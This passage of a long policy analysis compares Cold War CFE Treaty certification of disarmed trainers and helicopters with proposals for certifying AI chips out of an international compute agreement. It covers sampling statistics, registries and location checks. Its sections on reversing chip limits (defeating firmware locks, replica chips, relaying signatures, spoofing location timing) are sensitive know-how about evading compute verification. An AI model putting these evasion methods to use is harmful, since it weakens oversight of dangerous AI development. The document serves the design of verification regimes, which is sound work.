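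Disputes would have left more of a record, at least in Washington. The U.S. Department of State's 2011 report listed 20 compliance issues for Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Russia, most carried over from earlier years. They include excess tanks and artillery, troops stationed without the host country's consent and missing notices. The list does not mention disarmed trainers or converted helicopters, though one issue concerns "possible unreported holdings" in Armenia of equipment subject to the treaty, which could include such aircraft.

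The lack of recorded complaints is mild evidence that certification worked without serious trouble, but it could also mean that few governments looked closely at old trainers, or that owners settled complaints before anyone wrote them down.

The list does include disputes over a similar problem. The treaty covered "look-alikes", armored vehicles that resemble a troop carrier or infantry fighting vehicle but cannot carry a combat squad. The United States complained that Russia had failed to declare some look-alikes. It said Russia had also improperly reported some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and later dropped them from its reports. It also objected to armored vehicles that Russia had designated as ambulances. Armenia had apparently failed to declare some vehicles as well.

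Look-alike armored vehicles had no certification inspection. Their owners declared them, and inspectors who came across one could have its doors and hatches opened and look in from outside. There were many more armored vehicles than trainers, and governments had more reason to care about them. The lack of similar disputes over aircraft may therefore be due as much to governments paying less attention as to certification.

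The department reported recurrent trouble in Belarus with access and site diagrams. At a review conference in 2006, Belarusian representatives argued that the host decided where a site's boundary ran, while the United States held that it followed the outermost natural or man-made boundary. If the host drew the boundary, it could have left out the hangar of a unit that had only certified aircraft on a shared base, which could have kept inspectors from reaching the unit for later checks.

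The 2011 report also shows how few inspections were available by then. Between December 2009 and November 2010, the United States carried out one in Azerbaijan and none in Armenia or Belarus. Its NATO allies carried out five in Armenia, three in Azerbaijan and ten in Belarus. Five of the ten in Belarus were above the quota, which Belarus allowed if the inspecting country paid the full cost. Governments willing to pay could therefore inspect a country's certified helicopters more often than the quota provided, but only if the host agreed.

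### How the checks ended

On July 14, 2007, Russia notified the Netherlands, which kept the treaty's official documents, that it would suspend its participation in 150 days. From December 12, it sent no more data and refused every inspection. The United States held that neither the treaty nor the circumstances Russia cited justified the suspension, and NATO members continued to observe the treaty for the time being.

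States Parties had applied the treaty provisionally since July 1992, and the ceilings took effect in November 1995. Inspectors therefore had 11 full years of 15 percent quotas before Russia closed its bases to them in December 2007. If they had chosen sites at random and used every inspection, a Russian unit that was an object of verification throughout would have had about an 83 percent chance of at least one visit in those years. Russia also stopped reporting how many certified trainers and combat support helicopters it had and where they were.

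The suspension did not put any certified aircraft back into the count, but if Russia had refitted them, other governments would have had to detect it without seeing inside. Losing that access may have been a modest loss for the trainers, many of which were 1960s and 1970s designs that air forces were retiring anyway. It mattered more for the Mi-8, which stayed in service in large numbers.

In November 2011 the United States stopped carrying out some of its obligations toward Russia, including accepting Russian inspections, and its allies did the same. The remaining States Parties continued to carry out the treaty among themselves. In March 2020 the US Air Force command for Europe and Africa was still instructing its units that the United States had to receive on-site inspections and submit data (USAFE-AFAFRICA (2020)). An American helicopter in Germany of a type on both lists, such as the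 OH-58 Kiowa, would have remained open to internal inspection as long as the United States declared it to be combat support.

Russia completed its withdrawal on November 7, 2023. The same day, the NATO members that were States Parties announced they would suspend the treaty's operation for as long as necessary. The American suspension took effect on December 7 and applied to every other State Party, including those that had continued to accept inspections.

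## What could be disabled on an AI chip, and what an inspector could confirm

Mechanics could disarm a MiG-21U because its weapons equipment consisted of separate panels, boxes and rails, and inspectors could then check that those parts were gone. An AI chip has few removable parts. Its owner could still limit it in several ways, but the changes that are easiest to see are mostly the easiest to undo.

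### Which chips an agreement would cover

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft agreement. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. The draft would control the training of AI models, in which a computer sets a model's internal parameters by processing huge amounts of data. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations, and require monitoring of those above 10^22.

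To enforce this, the draft agreement covers any cluster of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, their machines exchange more than 25 gigabits per second, or they work on a task together over a network. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues define coverage by capacity because they see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips.

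The original definition had no memory limit. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an evader could have hidden thousands of chips at small sites, each below the limit on computing speed, and trained a model over the internet. The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the evader's cost and requires five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

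The change makes a large difference for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed but more memory, 96 gigabytes to the H100's 80. The old definition would have allowed an owner to keep more than 100 H20s in one room without registering them, while the new one allows only 13.

The draft adds up capacity, so a weaker chip counts for less. A chip with half the speed and half the memory of an H100 would count as half an H100, whereas a MiG-21U was either counted or not. The draft does not specify whether an owner could lower a chip's count by altering it. It does forbid governments to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to take a cluster out of coverage, and a strict reader might apply that to alterations too.

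### Whether owners need a way out

Under the draft, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the agreement's technical body has certified their destruction. Making a chip permanently inoperable counts as destruction, but the owner may not sell or salvage the parts without permission. The CFE Treaty was more lenient, since it let owners keep most of what they removed from an aircraft. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and likewise assumes that inspectors who find hidden chips will bring them under monitoring or dismantle them.

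The obvious argument for an alternative to destroying chips is cost. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so destroying 10,000 would have meant scrapping more than $300 million of equipment, much of it useful for medical imaging or weather forecasting. A government might accept limits more readily if it could keep such equipment in ordinary use.

Continued monitoring would preserve most of that value, however, because the draft lets owners keep their chips in monitored facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. An exit would mainly help owners who need the hardware on their own premises, or who will not let foreign inspectors near it. Chips also last only a few years, while an Mi-8 can fly for decades, so the owner of an old chip might wait for it to become worthless.

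Releasing chips would also create a stock that a cheating government could use. By the draft's figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the upper training threshold in about 12 days. If the owner could undo the changes in a weekend, certification would give other countries very little extra time. The risk grows as training methods improve. Estimates cited by Scher and colleagues suggest that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, so a limit that made a chip harmless in one year might not be strict enough two years later.

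*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that countries making advanced chips could export versions with limited networking to states that would not receive normal ones. This resembles the distinction between combat support and attack helicopters, except that the manufacturer would weaken the chip before the sale.

None of these proposals appears to use CFE certification as a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) mentions the CFE Treaty in one sentence of an appendix. The MIRI draft cites the nuclear treaties INF and START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents for its inspections. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws lessons from a database of 33 treaties but does not name the CFE Treaty. The comparison here between disarmed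 aircraft and altered chips therefore appears to be new, and it has not had the scrutiny a published proposal would have received.

### Where the changes could be made

In an H100, the processor and its memory sit side by side in one sealed package. The package is mounted on a circuit board, the board goes into a server, and cables and switches connect the servers. An owner could make changes at any of these levels.

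| Change | Cost to a developer of large models | How an owner could reverse it | How an inspector could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cables and switches between chips | High for training, lower for running finished models | Reconnect them | By eye |
| Disable the link circuits inside the chip | The same | Defeat the fuse or lock that disables them | Performance test |
| Reduce the memory | Each model needs more chips | Very hard if the memory is missing, easier if it is only switched off | X-ray if missing, performance test if switched off |
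| Blow internal fuses | Depends on which functions they disable | Hard, unless the chip can be made to ignore them | Performance test, or an examination that destroys the chip |
| Lock the firmware | Depends on which functions it restricts | Install other firmware or defeat the lock | Performance test or a signed report from the chip |
| Rebuild the board for another use | Loses the fast links and the fit with servers | Move the chip to another board | By eye, with X-ray for hidden connections |

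### Cutting the links between chips

Large models do not fit on one chip, so developers split the work among many chips, which exchange intermediate results throughout training. Running a finished model, called inference, usually requires much less communication between chips. Scher and colleagues argue that chips connected by slow cables could therefore do inference but not large-scale training, at least with the methods of 2025. Five of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten include limits on the speed of these connections to control chips under monitoring, but none of the five is described as using the limits to release chips.

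Removing the external cables and switches would be the closest equivalent to taking a missile rail off a wing. Inspectors could see the change at once, but a technician could undo it within hours. Cut connections on the circuit board would take longer to repair, and inspectors might need an X-ray to confirm the cuts because the wires run through several layers.

An owner could not cut every connection, because a chip needs some way to receive work from the rest of the computer. The chip can use the same route, more slowly, to exchange data with other chips. Under the MIRI draft, chips with slow links would still be covered if they stayed in the same building. To take them out of coverage, the owner would also have to scatter them in groups of 16 or fewer.

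Nvidia and the US government tested a milder version of this idea. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with the links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, from 600 and 900 respectively. Both new chips kept their full speed for AI calculations.

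Both chips remained useful for training, though the rule was meant to hinder it at large scale. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, with software designed around the slower links. Scher and colleagues put that training run at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the level at which their draft would ban training.

By then the United States had abandoned this approach. The rules it announced in October 2023 dropped link speed as a criterion and relied on total computing speed and computing speed per unit of chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls.

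The H800 is weaker evidence against a drastic cut in connection speed. The 25 gigabits per second in the MIRI draft, about three gigabytes per second, applies to connections between machines, while the H800's 400 gigabytes per second was the speed between chips. The two are not directly comparable, but the gap of more than a hundredfold shows how mild the export restriction was. MIRI's later work on distributed training gives a better reason to doubt such a cut, because it treats training over ordinary internet connections as a threat worth preventing.

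### Taking away memory

A chip with less memory can hold less of a model, so a developer needs more chips and has to move more data between them. Less memory also makes inference on large models more expensive, which is a disadvantage for an owner that wants to keep the chip for inference.

The memory in an H100 consists of stacks bonded next to the processor inside the package. If the manufacturer left out a stack, adding it later would be very hard, because that would require the kind of factory that assembled the chip. An X-ray could show that the stack was missing. Only the manufacturer could make this change, and only to new chips, because removing a stack from a finished chip would probably ruin the chip.

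The realistic option for a chip already in use would be to switch off part of its memory electronically, which would not change how the chip looks in an X-ray. Even an unaltered H100 has room for six memory stacks and uses only five, so an inspector could not tell how much memory works by counting the blocks in an X-ray.

Gaming cards carry separate memory chips soldered around the processor, where they are easier to see and replace. Workshops in China have reportedly rebuilt Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards with 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 24. If memory were removed from such a card, a skilled workshop could therefore put it back. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards from their analysis because the cards fall outside the class of AI accelerators they study.

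### Blowing fuses

Many chips contain tiny electronic fuses that the manufacturer can blow once to set permanent options. Manufacturers already use them to turn off defective sections and sell the chip as a cheaper model. Nvidia's H100 leaves 12 of its 144 processor clusters unused. Manufacturers could also use fuses to disable the links or cut the computing speed, and the owner could not repair the blown fuses with ordinary tools.

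However, an attacker doesn't need to alter the fuse if they can make the chip's software ignore its setting. In 2009, some buyers of AMD's Phenom II processors switched on cores that AMD had disabled. AMD had disabled the cores to create different products, not to stop a government from using them, but the circuits were still on the chip.

Inspectors could not detect a blown fuse by eye or with ordinary X-ray equipment. Laboratories can image features that small, but only slowly and on specially prepared samples. An inspection team would instead have to run test programs to measure the speed of the chip's links, memory and calculations.

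A chip that gives a slow result might still be able to run faster, because the owner could have installed software that detects the test and holds the chip back, much like pulling a circuit breaker on a helicopter before an inspection. The inspectors would need to install the test software themselves, and preferably run it in a machine they supplied. The CFE Treaty allowed owners to refuse such tests, but an agreement that relied on fuses could not, because inspectors would have no other evidence.

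The owner would often need the manufacturer's help as well. A country may be unable to blow the fuses on its Nvidia chips without Nvidia, so it would depend on a foreign company that other governments might suspect of helping its own side.

### Locking the firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that controls how a chip operates. A firmware change could cap the chip's speed or block its links, and an owner could apply it to thousands of chips in a day at little cost. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose chips that would connect only to a list of approved chips and need periodic authorization to keep working.

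The weakness is that whoever can install approved firmware can also remove the restriction. If the manufacturer held the key, its government might compel it to unlock one country's chips but not another's. More basically, Scher and colleagues note that owners of existing chips could decline to install the new firmware, and that current security would probably not withstand an attack by a capable state.

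Nvidia's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining on its gaming graphics cards shows how such a lock can fail. The RTX 3060, launched in February 2021, had a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the card's mining speed. Nvidia described the limiter as a check involving the card's driver, its firmware and the chip. It first failed in March 2021. Nvidia extended the limiter to other cards, but by May 2022 miners had software that restored full mining speed on most of them.

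The people who defeated Nvidia's limiter wanted to earn a few more dollars a day from each card. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model would have far more money and a stronger motive. But Nvidia built the limiter to steer miners toward a different product, and no outside inspectors checked the result. A lock designed from the start for an agreement between adversaries might do better.

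The speed at which a workaround can spread is harder to fix. Rearming 500 trainers would have meant rewiring 500 aircraft, but once somebody has broken a firmware lock, the same software may unlock every chip of that model, including those that inspectors have already certified.

### Rebuilding the board

An owner could also move the chip from a server board to one designed for something else, such as a workstation, a hospital scanner or a vehicle. The new board could leave out the connectors for fast links and supply less power. The processor and its memory would remain intact, so the change would mostly make the chip harder to use in a data center.

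An inspector could recognize the board by eye and check it against photographs, as CFE inspectors did with an equipment bay. An X-ray might reveal a connector hidden under another component. This change looks the most like the modification of the MT-LB troop carrier of all the changes, because the machine would stay whole but no longer suit its old role.

Reversal is easier than it sounds. After the US export rules of October 2023, press reports described Chinese workshops taking the processors off RTX 4090 gaming cards and mounting them on boards better suited to servers. This takes skill and equipment, and some chips fail, but it requires no access to the inside of the processor.

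### What would count as disarmed

The CFE Treaty required recategorized helicopters to give up guided missiles but let them keep guns and rockets, while reclassified trainers had to give up all weapons. Each standard may have a counterpart for AI chips.

Under a standard like the one for helicopters, a chip could keep its computing power for inference and small training jobs but lose the ability to work in large groups. Owners would like this because the chip would keep most of its commercial value. But a helicopter's guided missiles needed their own rails, sights and wiring, while training and inference use the same arithmetic circuits. Large-scale training differs from other work mainly in how much the chips communicate, and developers have adapted to slower communication on the H800.

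Applying the helicopter standard to a chip also assumes that what the chip can still do is acceptable. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for inference to contribute much to building superintelligence. They expected this to change if models kept improving. A chip certified as fit only for inference might then become dangerous without anyone altering it, because its owner could run a more capable model on it, whereas a converted Mi-8 could not gain a guided missile through a software download.

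Under the trainer standard, the chip would become useless for AI. The closest approach in the MIRI draft is a limit on numerical precision, meant to separate AI work from other computing in monitored facilities. AI calculations mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while many scientific simulations use 64. A chip that could calculate only with 64-bit numbers could still forecast the weather. It could also train a model, since 64-bit numbers can replace less precise ones, but an H100 restricted this way would train more than ten times more slowly. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limit precision or computing speed.

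Either standard would need a different kind of evidence than CFE inspectors used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that many older inspections had to establish whether a substance was present, while AI inspections would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The CFE protocols avoided that judgment by defining a capability as a list of parts. For chips, the list would be mostly measured limits, such as a maximum link speed, and inspectors would have to trust their measurements.

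The list would also go out of date quickly. The CFE Treaty named seven trainer models in 1990 and never needed to add another, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection protocols to need continuous revision because AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. A new chip could require its own removal list and test programs, and a new training method could make an old list inadequate.

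### What tamper protection could add

Tamper evidence, such as a seal that shows when somebody has opened an enclosure, could make up for some of these weaknesses. Seals would have been impractical on aircraft, but nobody services the inside of a chip package, so a broken seal there would be much harder to explain away. Technicians do, however, remove boards and cooling equipment for repairs.

A stronger version would permanently disable the chip if anyone broke into the enclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates the feasibility of such tamper-proof chips as medium and estimates one to five years of development. The design would protect against physical attacks but not against an unlock sent through the chip's normal connections, which is the greatest risk to a firmware lock.

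Inspectors would also have to know that a chip was the one they had certified. A stamped number like a helicopter's would not be enough, as Scher and Thiergart consider basic serial numbers too easy for an adversary to defeat. They suggest giving each chip a secret cryptographic key or using its tiny manufacturing variations as a fingerprint, which they rate as highly feasible within one to three years. A chip with such an identity could also sign a report of which firmware it is running, though inspectors could trust the report only as far as they trusted the hardware that produced it.

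*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains why this is harder than ordinary computer security. Security features usually protect a chip's owner from outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker. The owner has the chip in its own building and, if it is a government, may gain a military advantage by tampering with it. The paper concludes that tamper protection may need to be unusually reliable, and suggests regular audits against standards modeled on the US government's rules for cryptographic equipment.

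Other researchers want to build verification into the chip itself. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes proposed devices that would enforce rules agreed among several countries and refuse to perform forbidden computations. It argues that new technology may be needed because inspectors in a data center would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted from prohibited computations. It also reports that the devices may take several years to develop and deploy.

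Scher and colleagues made a similar estimate for their draft. They expected that mechanisms able to withstand a state that cheats but fears being caught would take two to five years from 2025 to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since a 2024 study gave the same range. They thought producing enough new chips with these features might take four years, while adding the features to existing chips could take one or two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

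Most of this research aims to keep chips under control, and much of it would not release them from an agreement's limits. A certified MiG-21U no longer counted toward the CFE limits, but a chip that stops working unless an authority renews its license would still be subject to the agreement. A government that wanted its chips released might reject this arrangement, while one that feared cheating might insist on it.

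## A worked procedure for certifying AI chips out of an agreement

Suppose a company wants to take 100,000 Nvidia H100s out of an agreement like the MIRI draft and keep using them. At 2025 prices, the batch is worth about $3 billion. The company will disable the fast links between the chips, so each can still run trained models but is a poor choice for large-scale training. Assume for now that no software can switch the links back on, though this may be optimistic.

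The draft agreement would have to change first. It would still cover the altered chips if they stayed together, and it forbids splitting up clusters to escape coverage. The procedure below therefore assumes an extra clause under which a certified chip no longer counts. The procedure also makes the company's government answerable to the other member countries, since the company would not be a party to the agreement.

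### The steps and where they come from

This procedure takes the order of its steps and most of its deadlines from the CFE rules, and fills some of the gaps with published proposals. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors pick a random sample of chips by their identifiers and check them for tampering. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that the US government demand the return of randomly chosen chips at short notice. The remaining steps are new, untested suggestions.

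| Step | What happens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advance technical information | At least 90 days before altering the first chip, the owner's government sends a diagram of the links, a description of the change and the expected test results | CFE rules, with 42 days extended to 90 |
| 2. Reference chips | Other governments receive altered and unaltered chips to examine and attack | New suggestion |
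| 3. Notice | At least 15 days before inspections begin, they receive a list of every chip in the batch | CFE rules, with a cryptographic key added for each chip |
| 4. Site visit | Inspectors draw a random sample from the list | CFE rules for the visit, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* for the sample |
| 5. Test | Inspectors measure the sampled chips on their own machines | New suggestion |
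| 6. Completion notice | Within seven days, the owner's government reports which chips passed and who will hold them | CFE rules |
| 7. Objection period | Any government has 30 days to object, with reasons | CFE rules, with the reasons added |
| 8. Later checks | Holders send in randomly chosen chips within 48 hours | Avellar and Grunewald, with a performance test added |
| 9. Restored chips | One restored chip triggers a larger sample, and a second brings the whole batch back under the agreement | New suggestion |

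### Reference chips

Six weeks was enough for an engineer to read a diagram of a MiG-21U's weapon system. Governments that receive a chip diagram would also want to try to defeat the modification to the chip, which takes longer. The ninety-day period is a guess, and the first certification of a new chip model might need a year.

The reference chips, which had no equivalent in the CFE Treaty, would give laboratories something to attack. Other governments could pick, say, 40 serial numbers from the batch and have the owner alter half of those chips and leave the rest alone. Choosing by number would keep the owner from preparing special samples. Laboratories could cut some chips open and measure others, and a few sealed ones could go to the certification site for comparison.

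If a laboratory got the links working again during the 90 days, the owner would learn of the problem before altering $3 billion worth of chips. The United States had no such warning under New START because it converted its submarine tubes before the argument over the method began.

A weakness of this step is that a government that found a way around the change might keep it secret and use it on its own certified chips. Having several laboratories attack the chips independently would lower that risk, since if one hid a workaround, another would probably report it.

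### How many chips to test

Inspectors cannot test 100,000 chips, but they don't need to. If a share *p* of the batch is unaltered, one randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − *p* of being properly altered. The probability that *n* chips all look fine is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one unaltered chip is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95 percent chance of detection, inspectors need to sample *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) chips, which is roughly 3 divided by *p*. That is 299 chips if *p* is 1 percent and 2,995 if *p* is 0.1 percent.

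The formula treats each draw as independent, but inspectors would not test the same chip twice, so the exact numbers for a batch of 100,000 are a little lower. The last column uses the MIRI draft's estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold above which the draft bans training runs.

| Unaltered chips in the batch | Share | Sample by the formula | Exact sample | Time those chips need to reach 10^24 FLOP |
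|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 percent | 299 | 298 | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 2,950 | 4 months |
| 17 | 0.017 percent | 17,621 | about 16,200 | 23 months |

Seventeen H100s are just enough to exceed the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters, but inspectors would have to test about a sixth of the batch to find so few. A sample of 299 would be too small, because it could miss about 1,000 hidden chips, enough to finish a forbidden training run in less than two weeks. A sample of about 3,000 looks like a reasonable compromise. It could miss about 100 hidden chips, but they would need months to finish the run, and other governments might find them by other means in that time.

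The sample size needed to detect unaltered chips depends on their share of the batch and hardly at all on the size of the batch. With the same sample, an owner that certified 200,000 chips could therefore hide 2,000 with about the same risk of detection as 1,000 in a batch of 100,000. The agreement should set the number of hidden chips that would matter and calculate the sample for each batch from it, or else cap the size of a batch.

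Inspectors also have to select the chips individually rather than by server. H100s usually sit eight to a server, so an owner that left 1,000 chips unaltered could concentrate them in 125 of the 12,500 servers. If inspectors opened 38 servers at random and tested all 304 chips inside, they would have only about a 32 percent chance of including at least one of the 125.

Imperfect tests require larger samples. If a test catches an unaltered chip only 80 percent of the time, the sample needed to detect a 1 percent share of unaltered chips rises from 299 to 373. Properly altered chips will also fail sometimes. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would produce about three false alarms, so the rules should require a second test before anybody makes an accusation.

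### The workload beside a CFE visit

A full CFE team had about 48 sub-team hours, enough for 24 aircraft at two hours each. Nobody has published a time for certifying a chip, so the table uses three assumed times.

| Sub-team time per chip | Chips in one two-day visit | Visits for 299 chips | Visits for 2,995 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 288 | 1.04 | 10.4 |
| 30 minutes | 96 | 3.1 | 31.2 |
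| 2 hours, as assumed for a trainer | 24 | 12.5 | 124.8 |

Ten minutes is plausible if the test programs run unattended on many chips at once and the inspectors only have to confirm each chip's identity, plug it in and read the result. Half an hour may be more realistic if they also have to remove the chip from a server. At half an hour per chip, the larger sample would take 31 visits, more than the 23 that other states would have needed to examine all 550 trainers that one State Party could reclassify.

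A two-day limit makes little sense for this work. The CFE rules for destruction fit better, because they let inspectors stay throughout an announced period of 30 to 90 days. If the owner altered the batch over 90 days, a resident team could sample 33 finished chips a day. At half an hour per chip, three sub-teams could check them in under six hours. The team should choose each day's sample only after the owner has declared that day's output finished, so that the owner cannot give the sampled chips special treatment.

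The sample can only cover chips on the owner's list, however carefully inspectors draw it. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, missed Iraq's secret weapons program in the 1980s partly because it concentrated on declared facilities. Intelligence services and challenge inspections are needed to find unlisted chips.

### Whether the owner may refuse a test

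Sampling would not work if owners had a right to refuse tests, as helicopter owners did under the CFE Treaty. An owner with 1,000 unaltered chips would refuse whenever inspectors drew one of them. Allowing even three refusals in a sample of 299 would let most such owners pass, because the sample would contain only three unaltered chips on average.

A workable rule might let the owner refuse a test but count the refusal as a failure. An owner could then protect a design secret but would have to accept a larger sample or a delayed certification. The inspected government could also stop a test for safety reasons, provided that the chip stayed in joint custody and the team could later resume the test on it.

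### Protecting design secrets

Testing the chips outside their servers would protect the owner's customers. A removed chip holds no customer data or trained models once its memory has been cleared, whereas inspectors in a working data center might see a good deal of such information. This argues for a separate certification site, even though it adds handling and transport.

The chip's design is harder to protect, and it often belongs to a third party. The inspected country may have bought the chips from Nvidia, which would not want foreign officials running unknown software on them. Both sides could agree on the test programs in advance and publish the code. The programs would report only a few numbers, such as link speed, memory bandwidth and calculation speed. Inspectors could bring two identical test machines and let the escort team choose which one to use. The hosts could keep the other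 and take it apart to look for spying equipment, while the inspectors could still trust the machine they used.

Secrecy is a modest problem for an H100, since a rival government can buy one and cut it open. But a country that had designed its own military AI chip might refuse to hand over a reference chip. The MIRI draft would let its technical body use more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but that concession covers monitored chips and would be a poor basis for releasing a secret chip from monitoring. Such a chip should probably be ineligible for release, as specialized attack helicopters were for recategorization.

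### Binding a serial number to the silicon

A sticker can be moved from one chip to another. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. By Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved setting up non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find after the real servers had left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone present against a list sent in advance, looking for tampered labels, and confirming that the equipment works.

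They also suggest a stronger check. Advanced AI chips already contain a secret cryptographic key, with a matching public key that can be shared freely. Inspectors could first screen chips by serial number, then send a powered-on chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspectors verify the signature with the public key. A replica could not produce the signature. The alternative, a fingerprint based on manufacturing variations, still needs research on its security and feasibility, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

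The signature shows that the right key was used, but not that the chip on the bench produced it. An owner could wire a replica to relay the inspectors' challenge to a genuine chip in another building. Inspectors could prevent this by running the test on their own machine in a shielded room with no network connection. They would also have to trust the list of public keys. If the manufacturer kept copies of the secret keys, its government could obtain them and fake any chip on the list.

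In certification, the key also ties the test result to one processor for as long as that processor exists, even if a workshop moves it to another board. The permanently stamped number on a converted helicopter served the same purpose, but an inspector could read it with a flashlight.

### Registries of chips

A list of keys is useful only if somebody records where the chips are. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed an international registry where chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, with an identifier added to each chip during production. It argued that secretly made "ghost chips" would be a small problem because advanced chips are very hard to manufacture. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also record each chip's declared use, have customs agencies check shipments against the record, and have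 certified third parties do routine audits.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a registry of owners and locations highly feasible within a year. That may be right for new chips leaving a few factories, but the records for chips already sold are patchy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, holds license applications and export filings. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these show how many chips were shipped over time but not how many are at a site today. The general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs, though one class of approved foreign data centers must keep them and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central registry of chip ownership.

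The MIRI draft would require a register of every cluster above its limit, including serial numbers "where available", updated at least every 90 days. Smaller groups of chips would go unregistered, on the assumption that few loose chips will be unaccounted for once governments have cataloged the clusters. Certification would release 100,000 chips at a time, which would undermine that assumption, so certified chips would need their own register.

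### Location checks and US law in late 2026

A registry records where a chip should be, and location verification tests whether it is there. In the version under development, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a request and times its signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometers of the server. Signals in optical fiber are about a third slower, which narrows the estimate to about 400 kilometers.

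Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own version, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Owners could cheat by adding delay, by using unusually fast private lines to make a chip look closer than it is, or by taking over one of the servers. The method also fails while a chip is in a warehouse or on a truck.

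By early December 2026, the United States was close to writing such checks into law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had since agreed to include it in the final package. Congress still had to pass the package.

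The bill is less demanding than it may sound. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, lists facility inspections, company statements and timed signals as three ways to comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, but they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. It has since said it will make some foreign cloud providers use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

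None of this would let another country check an American chip. The bill covers only exported chips, and the reports go to US officials. Nvidia's system relies on Nvidia's own servers, which a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust. Location data also doesn't show whether a chip's links are still disabled. An agreement could use the technology, but it would need servers under joint control and a separate test of the chip.

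### Why later checks are harder for chips

Certified trainers belonged to governments and flew from military airfields, and no country could have more than 550 of them. The example batch is about 180 times that limit, and each chip fits in a backpack.

Chips also change hands. Some buyers deal directly with Nvidia, and others with server makers or one of a few large distributors, which sell to many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under US rules, Nvidia and the server makers are generally not responsible for what a reseller does unless they knew of a plan to divert the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making the last recorded holder responsible, which would give every seller a reason to record the sale.

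Private ownership limits where inspectors can go. Even under the CFE Treaty, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, Germany declared on ratification that inspectors outside military installations would not enter homes, and that challenge inspections of other premises there would take place only during business hours. These limits did little to hinder inspections of helicopters, but a certified chip might be in someone's home.

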